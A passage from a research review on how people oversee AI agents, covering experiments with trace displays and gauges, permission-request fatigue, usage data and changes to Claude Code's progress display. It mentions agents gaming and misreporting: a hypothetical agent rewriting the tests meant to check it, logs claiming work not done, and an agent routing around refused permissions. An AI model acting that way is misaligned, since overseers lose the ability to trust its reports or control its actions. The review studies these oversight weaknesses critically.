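A gauge also reproduces any confusion in its training examples. The Harvard group first included a non-binary category for gender but removed it, partly because the probes confused non-binary gender with sexual orientation. They noticed because they knew what the category should mean. An operator who sees only a gauge's label and a percentage could not easily discover such a mistake.

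Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers with a background in science or technology, tried TalkTuner. They liked seeing the internal readings, which helped them notice biased answers and gave them a stronger sense of control. The study explored a design and did not measure whether people intervened at the right times. Chen and colleagues compare their gauges to early fuel gauges in cars, which swung wildly as the car moved but could still show whether there was any petrol in the tank. This is a fair defence of an imprecise gauge when one person is watching one system, but someone overseeing twelve agents would get frequent false alarms from gauges that swing like this.

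The most useful gauge for agent seven would show whether it is working towards a goal that the user did not set. This gauge would be far harder to build than one for age. Its designer would need many labelled examples of agents with wrong goals, and the probe might detect only the kinds of wrong goal in those examples. The designer would also need access to the model's activations. The Harvard group chose an open model for that reason, and a company that rents a closed model usually can't attach a probe to it.

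### Does research on older automation apply?

The best argument for applying the older research to these signals, which are very unlike a pressure reading, is that the operator has not changed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight from researchers in psychology, law and computer science, describes monitoring as signal detection. The overseer gathers cues until the evidence is strong enough to justify stepping in. The right information has to be available, and she has to notice it and interpret it correctly. This description fits a pilot with a caution light as well as someone supervising coding agents.

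Mitchell and colleagues also base their argument on human limits. They argue that Bainbridge's ironies apply fully to agents, and they add a feedback loop that the plants she described did not have. If developers train agents on users' approval, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident and oversimplified reports. This feedback loop is a prediction, and the evidence so far that agents weaken oversight comes largely from developers' accounts of their own experience and studies of simpler AI tools.

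Research on displays, however, also depends on facts about the machine, such as a plant having independent sensors that an operator can check against each other. Agents have some signals like this, such as missed heartbeats, bills from the model's provider and the server's log of changed files. But the agent's report and its displayed reasoning come from the same model as its work, and agent seven can edit the tests that are supposed to check it, whereas a valve can't rewrite its own sensor. The difference is smaller in practice, since the valve light at Three Mile Island showed only the command sent to the valve and the 737 MAX software relied on too few sensors. Agents make it easier to repeat those mistakes, because a self-report takes no extra work to display.

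Older displays also relied on a list of known faults. The pilots could do better with labelled lights because somebody had known which lights to install. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents are meant to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions or every failure in advance. This applies mainly to what the agent does. ASP has a good list of faults for the systems around the agent, including expired credentials and exhausted budgets, and the research on named warnings should apply there almost unchanged. No list of faults was ever complete, even for older displays, and Norman doubted in 1989 that anyone could build a monitor for faults in general.

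The machine's behavior also has to stay much the same from month to month, or the operator's experience and any displayed reliability figure will go out of date. Gaube and colleagues list drift in a model's performance among the risks of AI, and note that some warning signs emerge only when someone looks at many cases together. A provider may also replace the model behind an agent overnight, after which a year of experience could mislead the operator. Engineers change industrial plants and aircraft too, but they usually tell the crew and often retrain them. A display could at least show when the model last changed and how many cases since then its reliability figure is based on.

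*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes that agents gain independence the way driver assistance did in cars. Driver assistance began with functions that the driver had to watch constantly and became more independent step by step as it proved reliable. Agents would likewise get less supervision only after measured improvement. This is sensible, but the measurements support the next step only if the agent's tasks stay similar. Good results at fixing bugs, for example, are weak evidence of how well an agent will change a database.

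The fourth assumption is that the operator is trained. Reactor crews hold licences and rehearse emergencies, whereas many people who oversee an agent are simply its users, with their own work to finish. Gaube and colleagues say that organisations must assign people to oversight and train them. Where organisations don't, results from professional crews may overestimate how well people will use a detailed display. They could also underestimate how much the display would help, since licensed crews may have gained nothing from watching an agent carry out procedures they already knew by heart.

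The laboratory experiments may apply better to the oversight of AI agents than their critics usually allow. Critics often object that students with an hour's practice can't stand in for experts, but an experienced developer who uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language is, for that task, much closer to the student than to the reactor crew.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. They also reply that agents are changing faster than people can learn how they behave. The second reply is stronger, because people have learned to supervise fast and complicated machines before, but those machines mostly stayed the same while people were learning.

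## Experiments with people overseeing AI agents

Several experiments from 2026 have people judge an AI agent's work, so they bear on agent oversight more directly than studies of reactors and cockpits do. Some of them vary how much of the agent's trace people see or how it is arranged.

### Small errors in a long trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Its interface shows the plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

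In the first study, participants had the agent do three tasks at once. Together, the agent and user got 1 of 9 completed pizza orders wrong, 5 of 10 recipe collections, and 10 of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items as added to the cart, although the browser showed only two.

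These figures mix the agent's mistakes with the user's, so they don't show how often people miss an error. In the second study, participants therefore judged answers from finished runs. They always had the full trace, along with one of three summaries:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- The citation summary was a short text justifying the answer, with links to screenshots.
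- The specification was a checklist of what a correct answer had to satisfy, plus a list of assumptions the agent had made.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly, of 23 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Right answers judged correctly, of 12 | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| Mean time per answer | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows a sensible series of steps but not how well the agent carried them out. However, each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference between summaries. Participants also consulted the original trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary, so part of the specification's advantage may have come from extra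 reading of the trace.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the trace. Each requirement had a link to the evidence and a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each.

Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the old one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each. The small gain came entirely from right answers, two of which participants had rejected with the old interface. When they caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one, but the confidence interval for this difference includes zero.

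When people missed errors, they were more confident in their wrong judgements with the new interface, with confidence rising from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The estimate of the increase is imprecise, and its interval only just excludes zero, but the result is worrying because the display was meant to help people check.

In the second and third studies, a person did part of the system's work, a method called Wizard of Oz. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account even where it was false, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. Each tick was in effect a status indicator based on a self-report, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. Software that produced the annotations automatically might add further mistakes. However, many participants in the third study used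 the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces.

### How the steps fit together

A checklist of completed steps doesn't show how the steps depend on each other. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing these dependencies helps. Twenty people who used AI agents at least weekly watched replays of office tasks such as screening CVs. In one condition they had the prompt, a checklist of the agent's progress and the final output. In the other they also had a graph of the finished run, which software built from the trace. Each node stood for an operation, arrows showed where its data went, and participants could open a node to see its inputs and outputs.

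Participants correctly judged whether the agent had completed the task in 7 of 23 sessions without the graph and 15 of 23 with it. With the graph, they also recalled more of the agent's main steps (94% compared with 78%) and answered more questions about the process correctly (82% compared with 57%).

How much the graph helped depended on the error:

| Error | Judged correctly without graph | Judged correctly with graph |
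|---|---|---|
| Prompt sent two groups of news articles to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Prompt left out a separate list of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Agent read the old customer reviews but didn't use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Agent took a fictional place in a CV for a European one | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The graph shows an article sent to the wrong place as an arrow to the wrong node, and a missing list as a missing branch. With the fictional place, the graph looks normal because the agent took all the right steps but made a bad judgement within one of them. Similarly, if agent seven rewrote a working currency converter, a graph might show an orderly sequence of reading, editing and testing.

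The graph alone was also not enough. Participants who checked only the output were right in one of ten sessions, and the two who checked only the graph were both wrong. Those who compared sources, such as the prompt and the output, were right in 17 of 23. Since participants chose how to check, some of this difference may reflect how careful they already were.

Every run that Wu and colleagues replayed contained an error, so a participant who called all of them faulty would have got a perfect score. The study can't show whether the graph also leads people to reject runs without errors.

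Arrangement can matter even when two displays contain the same kinds of information. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) had eight people look up facts in finished traces, using either a new interface that separates reasoning, tool calls and files, or the agent's standard dashboard. Participants took 90 seconds per question with the new interface and 145 with the dashboard. Accuracy was 93% with the new interface and 80% with the dashboard, although a score of 50% lowered the dashboard's average. The quiz told participants what to look for and where to find it, whereas an operator who sees an amber light must first work out what to look for. The experiment therefore shows that a trace can be made quicker to search, but provides little evidence about diagnosis.

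### Checking each step as it happens

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, argue that people should take part while the agent is working, because an early mistake may affect everything after it before an operator reviews the finished work. Their agent, PISTA, runs inside Microsoft Excel and pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. It then explains the step and shows the formula and the cells involved. The user can ask a question, correct that step alone, or start a new branch while keeping the original.

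Twelve graduate students and four financial analysts each did one spreadsheet task with PISTA and another with a baseline agent. The baseline made all its changes at once and then wrote a summary. Each task had five parts, such as building a price formula or removing duplicates, and was meant to take at most 15 minutes.

Participants completed 53% of the parts with PISTA and 50% with the baseline. They found an average of 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 with the baseline, but these counts include problems that the tool pointed out, and Sabouri and colleagues report no significant difference. Participants' understanding did improve with PISTA. When they explained what the agent had done and why, raters counted 4.4 relevant points with PISTA and 2.9 with the baseline, a significant difference.

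Corrections also became easier. Prompts averaged 13 words when people could edit one step, compared with 28 when they had to describe the change to the baseline agent. People also sent fewer prompts than the baseline average of 4.00, though the paper gives two different averages for PISTA, 3.18 and 2.19.

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that taking part reveals errors that a later review would miss. They base this on interviews with participants, and the counts of problems found support it only weakly. Several participants also said they trusted PISTA more, and one felt less need to check its work thoroughly. Such trust could be misplaced when about half of the work is still incomplete, but the study didn't measure confidence in particular results, so it can't show whether participants' confidence became better or worse calibrated.

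PISTA combines pauses, explanations, visible formulas, local edits, branches and suggested questions. The experiment compared a version with all of these features to one with none, so it doesn't show which ones improved understanding, or whether explanations alone would have the same effect.

### Feeling careful and being careful

An operator may feel sure of her work, spend a long time checking it and still miss the fault. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, therefore measured oversight in three ways:

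- Perceived oversight is a person's own assessment. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met the requirements and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions.
- Behavioural oversight is what a person visibly does to check, such as reading the code, returning to the requirements, running tests or questioning the agent.
- Effective oversight is whether the person finds and fixes a planted defect.

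Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more it had a silent defect, which the automatic checks missed, and in the other two it had an obvious defect, which they caught. Participants could submit their work only after it passed the checks, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

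One silent defect was in code for adding up members' charges. Approved charges should increase a member's total, refunds should reduce it, and cancelled charges should have no effect. The agent's code treated refunds as cancellations and ignored them. For a member with an approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40, the code returns a total of $40 instead of zero.

The checks pass because they don't test how the code handles refunds. A participant who runs the supplied example again may see a correct total. If she tests a cancelled charge, she also gets the right answer, because the code correctly ignores cancellations. She has to test a refund or notice the mistake in the code. Then she has to realise that $40 is wrong, correct the code and test it again.

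Nine of twelve participants fixed this defect, but most of the others were harder to find:

| Task | Silent defects fixed | Mean confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping class times | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Listing who attended each class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Finding each machine's latest status | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Ordering a waiting list | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merging duplicate tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
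| Adding up charges | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The success rate varied ninefold between tasks, while average confidence stayed close to 4. Participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves nearly a point more thorough on the one they fixed. People who generally gave high thoroughness ratings did not check more than people who gave low ones.

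Records of participants' actions show that in 34 of the 43 failures, nothing they did could have revealed the defect. In six of these, they relied on the required check alone. In 23, they did something general, such as running the same example again or asking the agent to check its code. In the other five, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In the remaining nine failures, five participants produced output that exposed the defect but misread it, and four recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

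Participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% for those who didn't fix one. They also took nearly twice as long, at 10.8 minutes against 5.8. Counting clicks would not have identified these careful participants, and eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would succeed.

After the first three tasks, participants learned how well their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence hardly changed. The feedback may have helped, but everyone received it, so practice could also explain the rise.

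The obvious failures may have briefly made participants more watchful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second figure comes from six people. If the effect is real, one red light might make the operator of the twelve agents more watchful for the next few minutes but have little effect later that afternoon.

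### Noticing, finding the cause and being too sure

The experiments measured different things, so their results match up only in part:

| Study | Noticing a fault | Finding its cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 13 of 24 with either interface | Not scored | Higher for missed errors with the new interface |
| Wu and colleagues | 7 of 23 without the graph, 15 of 23 with it | Better recall of the process | Not measured |
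| Sabouri and colleagues | No significant difference reported | Fuller explanations of the agent's work | More trust in interviews |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 30 of 71 recognised through relevant tests | 26 of those 30 fixed | High whether or not people fixed the defect |
| Zhao and colleagues | Not tested | Faster search for known facts | Not measured |

The graph may have helped people notice faults because, without it, they had no view of how the steps connected. The annotated trace may not have helped because participants in the Magentic-UI study had the full trace in both conditions, so the new interface only made the trace easier to use. This would fit the earlier transparency experiments, in which extra information helped most when people couldn't easily get it another way. The results could also differ because of the scoring, since a display that only made people more suspicious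 would have scored well in the graph study but not in the Magentic-UI study.

None of the experiments directly measured whether a display helps people find the cause of a problem. A good test would ask them to name the faulty step and the right remedy. Dissanayake and colleagues had people fix defects, which is a similar test because people can hardly repair code without knowing what is wrong. But everyone in that experiment had the same display, so the results can't show whether the display helped.

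The programming study shows that people can be confident in work they have checked badly. Only the Magentic-UI study provides evidence that changing the display may worsen this overconfidence, and that evidence is based on 11 missed errors with each interface.

### What nobody has isolated

These experiments tested summaries placed beside a full trace, a checklist with and without a graph, and a final summary against control of each step. None of them isolates the effect of a single summary indicator for an AI agent. An experiment that did would show some people one light or score and others the separate measurements behind it, and keep everything else the same.

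The pass-or-fail check in the programming study is the closest equivalent to a single status light. Participants readily identified faulty code when the check failed, and often missed defects when it passed. But the defects that failed the check were also much cruder, such as a function that returned nothing, and a comment beside the failed check explained the problem. Nobody worked without the check, so the study can't show how much the check contributed to either result.

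The same tasks could provide a fairer test. Half the participants would see "passed", and the other half would see which requirements the checks had covered and that none of these involved refunds. If the second group tested refunds more often, that would show the single result had hidden the gap from the first group.

There is even less evidence about watching several agents. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study ran three tasks at once, but all with the same interface. AgentGUI can show many agents on one screen, yet the people in its experiment read one finished trace at a time, and Zhao and colleagues leave live supervision of several agents to future work. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025), which proposes an interface for guiding several agents, calls this kind of oversight "underexplored". None of these experiments tests the best argument for status lights, which is that they show a busy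 operator where to look.

### Few people, planted errors and short tasks

The experiments had between eight and 36 participants. The third Magentic-UI study had twelve participants, too few to detect a modest benefit. Its estimated effect on accuracy was 0.18 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94. That range includes both moderate harm and a large improvement, so the study does not show that the interface made no difference.

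Most participants also knew AI tools well, so people less familiar with them might do worse. But experience with agents may matter less than knowledge of the work. In the programming study, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with agents had no measurable relation to success. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are rough.

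Errors were far more common in these experiments than an operator would normally expect. Half the answers in the third Magentic-UI study were wrong, as was every run in the graph study, and two-thirds of the programming tasks began with defective code. As with the simulator experiments, detection rates would probably be lower in ordinary work. However, the low stakes of the experiments would tend to reduce detection. One programmer said that the tasks didn't seem important enough for more effort, and might have checked code for a real customer more carefully.

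Each judgement took minutes, whereas some agents work for hours. The tasks in the graph study were based on workflows whose longest path had five to ten steps, and a graph of an agent's full day might be as tiring to read as the trace. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) complain more generally in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. None of these studies followed operators long enough to show how they oversee an agent after it has worked well for weeks.

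Magentic-UI ran on GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third, and PISTA used Gemini 3.0 Flash. Newer models would probably make fewer of the same mistakes, so the agents' error rates in these experiments are a poor guide to those of current agents. People may still miss errors in the same ways, because a reasonable-looking process and a passed check will be just as reassuring when a better agent makes a mistake. If the remaining mistakes are also subtler, people may catch an even smaller share of them. The programming study's results are less likely to date because its planted defects don't depend on any model's ability, but Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge that short Python functions and a controlled agent can't reproduce the uncertainty of real development.

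## How people oversee AI agents at work

Interviews and usage records cover what people do with agents on their own projects, over months instead of minutes. They are weaker evidence of whether people catch mistakes, because usually nobody knows how many mistakes the agents made.

### Reviewing afterwards instead of watching

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day at work, and thirteen had programmed for at least seven years. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' company, partly because nondisclosure agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk.

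These developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most never chose to look at its reasoning, and the few who followed a log only glanced at it. They put their effort in before the agent started and after it finished. Beforehand, they wrote standing instructions, banned certain actions such as deleting files, and worked out a plan with the agent. Afterwards, they read the changes, ran tests or had another model judge the result.

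Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers didn't watch because they split their work into small tasks, which an agent finished quickly. If so, not watching was sensible, but it may not be when agents run for hours. How closely developers checked the code also depended on what it was for. One developer approved every line that had to fit into a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

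When developers did suspect trouble during a run, it was often because of an indirect clue, such as the run taking unusually long. Similarly, people supervising automated vehicles in the Coventry experiment intervened more the longer a vehicle stood still. Elapsed time is a crude status indicator, but anyone can read it without opening the trace. Correcting the agent mid-run was harder. One developer's agent didn't get back on track even when given the right context, so the developer stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again.

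### Shortcuts for deciding what to check

The developers described more code than they could read closely, and the interviews revealed four shortcuts for reviewing it:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

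The first is risky because the agent writes its plan before doing the work, so the plan can't show where the agent later departed from it. The second depends on the quality of the tests. One developer said that nobody would need to look at the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured every requirement, but the silent defects in the programming experiment showed how hard that is to guarantee. As for the fourth, one developer had released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when the answers agreed.

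Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair for people with too much to read, but the interviews can't measure how often each shortcut makes them miss a mistake. The researchers also inferred some of the assumptions from what people did, but a developer who reads only the plan may still know that the agent can depart from it.

Some developers also complained that they couldn't see how the agent reasoned or what happened to the data they sent it. One estimated that an agent's explanations of its actions were wrong about 10% of the time, and that it sounded just as confident when they were. Even a small fix could mean reviewing everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code.

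### Permission requests that nobody has time to read

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Most of these requests are for harmless actions, so they resemble an alarm that is nearly always false.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, report 18 interviews with software practitioners from June to August 2026, followed by a survey of 115 others. The 107 who answered the questions on permissions and oversight could choose several answers:

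| What respondents said they do | Share |
|---|---|
| **Permission requests** | |
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| **Oversight of the agent's work** | |
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let it run with little monitoring | 40.2% |
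| Watch which files it reads | 26.2% |

About three-quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain more privileges more carefully, and nearly two-thirds said the same of requests they hadn't expected. A third admitted becoming less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using a fast tool.

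People treat displayed reasoning in much the same way. In the survey, 67% of the full sample said they checked the agent's reasoning, logs or sequence of actions. But 42% of those who answered the later questions sometimes cut these checks short or skipped them because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee felt that following the reasoning closely turned them from a user of AI into "more of a maintainer of AI". Sometimes the display also made checking difficult. In one case the reasoning disappeared as soon as the final answer appeared, and another interviewee found the history of operations hard to check.

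Even so, 58% wanted a lasting log of what the agent had done, and 46% wanted to see what it had accessed. People can want a record they rarely read because it is mainly useful after something has gone wrong. One interviewee had needed such a record after refusing several of an agent's requests. The agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within the limits they had tried to set.

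Self-reports probably make oversight look better than it is. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what agents did, but almost half the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described only partial understanding or none. The survey also recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, so it may have attracted people with strong views on permissions.

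### How often people approve and interrupt

Usage records don't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions became more common too. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. (A turn is the agent's work from the moment it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.)

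Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. Beginners approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but there are other explanations. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. They may also set harder tasks, as the company acknowledges. And if their turns lasted nearly twice as long, a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would not mean they interrupted more often per minute.

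Users also sometimes interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000, they interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves. Claude itself sorted the reasons, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

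Outside researchers have since collected their own logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who agreed to publish them. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and objected after another 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Interruptions were about a tenth of all objections. This fits the interviews, in which developers mostly waited for the result and then dealt with what was wrong.

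The two datasets differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. In the published sessions, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted. Baumann and colleagues call the difference surprising. Their sample was early adopters working on public code, and language models classified the users' responses, so neither set of figures can establish which pattern holds for agent users in general.

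### Two reasons for a low intervention rate

Suppose the operator of the twelve agents receives 1,000 permission requests in a month, of which 30 would do harm. If she reads them all and refuses exactly those 30, she approves 97%. A colleague who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but can expect to stop only about one harmful action. The same approval rate can therefore result from justified reliance or from inattention. If the agents improved until only three requests in 1,000 were harmful, the careful operator would approve 99.7%, and judged by that rate she would look more careless.

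A low intervention rate is hard to interpret unless someone also measures how well the agent performs. Anthropic measured both among its own staff. From August to December 2025, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This pattern would be expected if the staff's reliance was justified, although Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

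The published coding sessions are harder to interpret. Developers kept 65% of the agent's lines when it wrote more than 99% of the code they saved to the project, and 56% when they and the agent both wrote code. Baumann and colleagues say the higher figure could reflect better work by the agent or less scrutiny by the user. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly all the code and 0.15 when both wrote it, which points towards less scrutiny. But users pushed back about equally often in both kinds of session, and the projects they hand over entirely may be different in kind.

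Sometimes people don't intervene because they can't. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), users could not easily steer five of the 30 agents surveyed until the agents had finished.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes ways to tell whether people review an agent's proposals or approve them as a formality. An organisation can record how long people take to approve proposals, how often they edit or reject them, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. It can also test for habituation by planting proposals that are wrong but harmless, with software that blocks the action if a reviewer approves it. The planted proposals are the most informative of these measures because the organisation already knows they are wrong.

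### A dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

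The testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own code at risk, so the test may exaggerate how much people miss at work. The company was also promoting its own product, "auto mode", which replaces most permission requests with that classifier. Still, most testers let an obvious command through, which is better evidence of inattention than any approval rate.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. People may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the two rates aren't directly comparable measures of vigilance. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with one substantial decision than with a stream of small ones. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks.

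Anthropic also reports that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is much weaker evidence than the test because people chose their own mode and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on most of the company's individual and team plans since 14 August 2026, so the earlier figures on approvals reflect habits people formed under a different default.

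### What a screen of several agents shows

A person who no longer approves each action depends more on the status display. Claude Code's agent view groups sessions by whether they need input, are working or are complete, and shows a count of each at the top. Anthropic's guide presents the view as an alternative to scrolling through transcripts.

Anthropic's announcement of the feature, *Agent view in Claude Code*, invites users to "jump in only when Claude needs you". This largely leaves the agent to decide when it needs attention, and an agent that has confidently misunderstood its task will not ask for help.

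In *Claude Code Agent View*, Greyling describes another group for sessions that have proposed a code change and are ready for review. A dot beside each row shows the result of the project's automatic checks, and he advises, "Green dot, you merge. Yellow dot, you look." The display therefore builds in the developers' second shortcut, which is to trust passing tests.

One row can also stand for several agents. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can hand a side task to a subagent, which works separately and returns a summary so that logs and search results don't fill the main conversation. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code used at least one subagent in 48% of the Claude Code sessions they collected. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that you can't really perceive what subagents are doing or what instructions they are using.

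Product pages can establish what a screen was designed to show, but not how often people open the conversation linked to a row or whether they open the right one.

### The dispute over "Read 3 files"

In 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's progress display so that it no longer named each file the agent read. Users saw a line such as "Read 3 files" and could press a key to expand it. Briefly's *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*, a digest of press coverage, reports that developers wanted the names so they could check security and notice early when the agent was using the wrong material. One user wrote on the forum Hacker News that they had often known when to interrupt and add context because they could see which files the agent was reading.

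Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, defended the change as a simplification that let people focus on code changes and command output. After the complaints, he explained on Hacker News that users could restore full file paths with the existing "verbose" setting. Cursor, a rival coding tool, had a similar problem in January 2026. A user reported in *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat* that file names were missing, and a reply confirmed that they disappeared once the agent finished reading.

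Forum complaints don't measure how many people used the file names, but the permissions survey gives a rough idea, since 26% of respondents said they watched which files an agent reads. The change took an early warning away from this sizeable minority, though Cherny may well be right that most people prefer the shorter line. Users could still see the names by pressing a key, but they needed a reason to press it. An unexpected file name had often been that reason, and "Read 3 files" looks the same whether the agent has opened the right files or the wrong ones.

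Claude Code also stopped displaying the model's thinking by default. Cherny, again posting as bcherny, said the change was made "since most people don't look at it", that it reduced delays, and that users could turn the display back on. However, how often people look at a detail is a poor measure of its value. An operator who reads agent seven's reasoning once a month would appear in the usage data as someone who hardly ever looks, even if they caught the agent rewriting the payment tests when they did.
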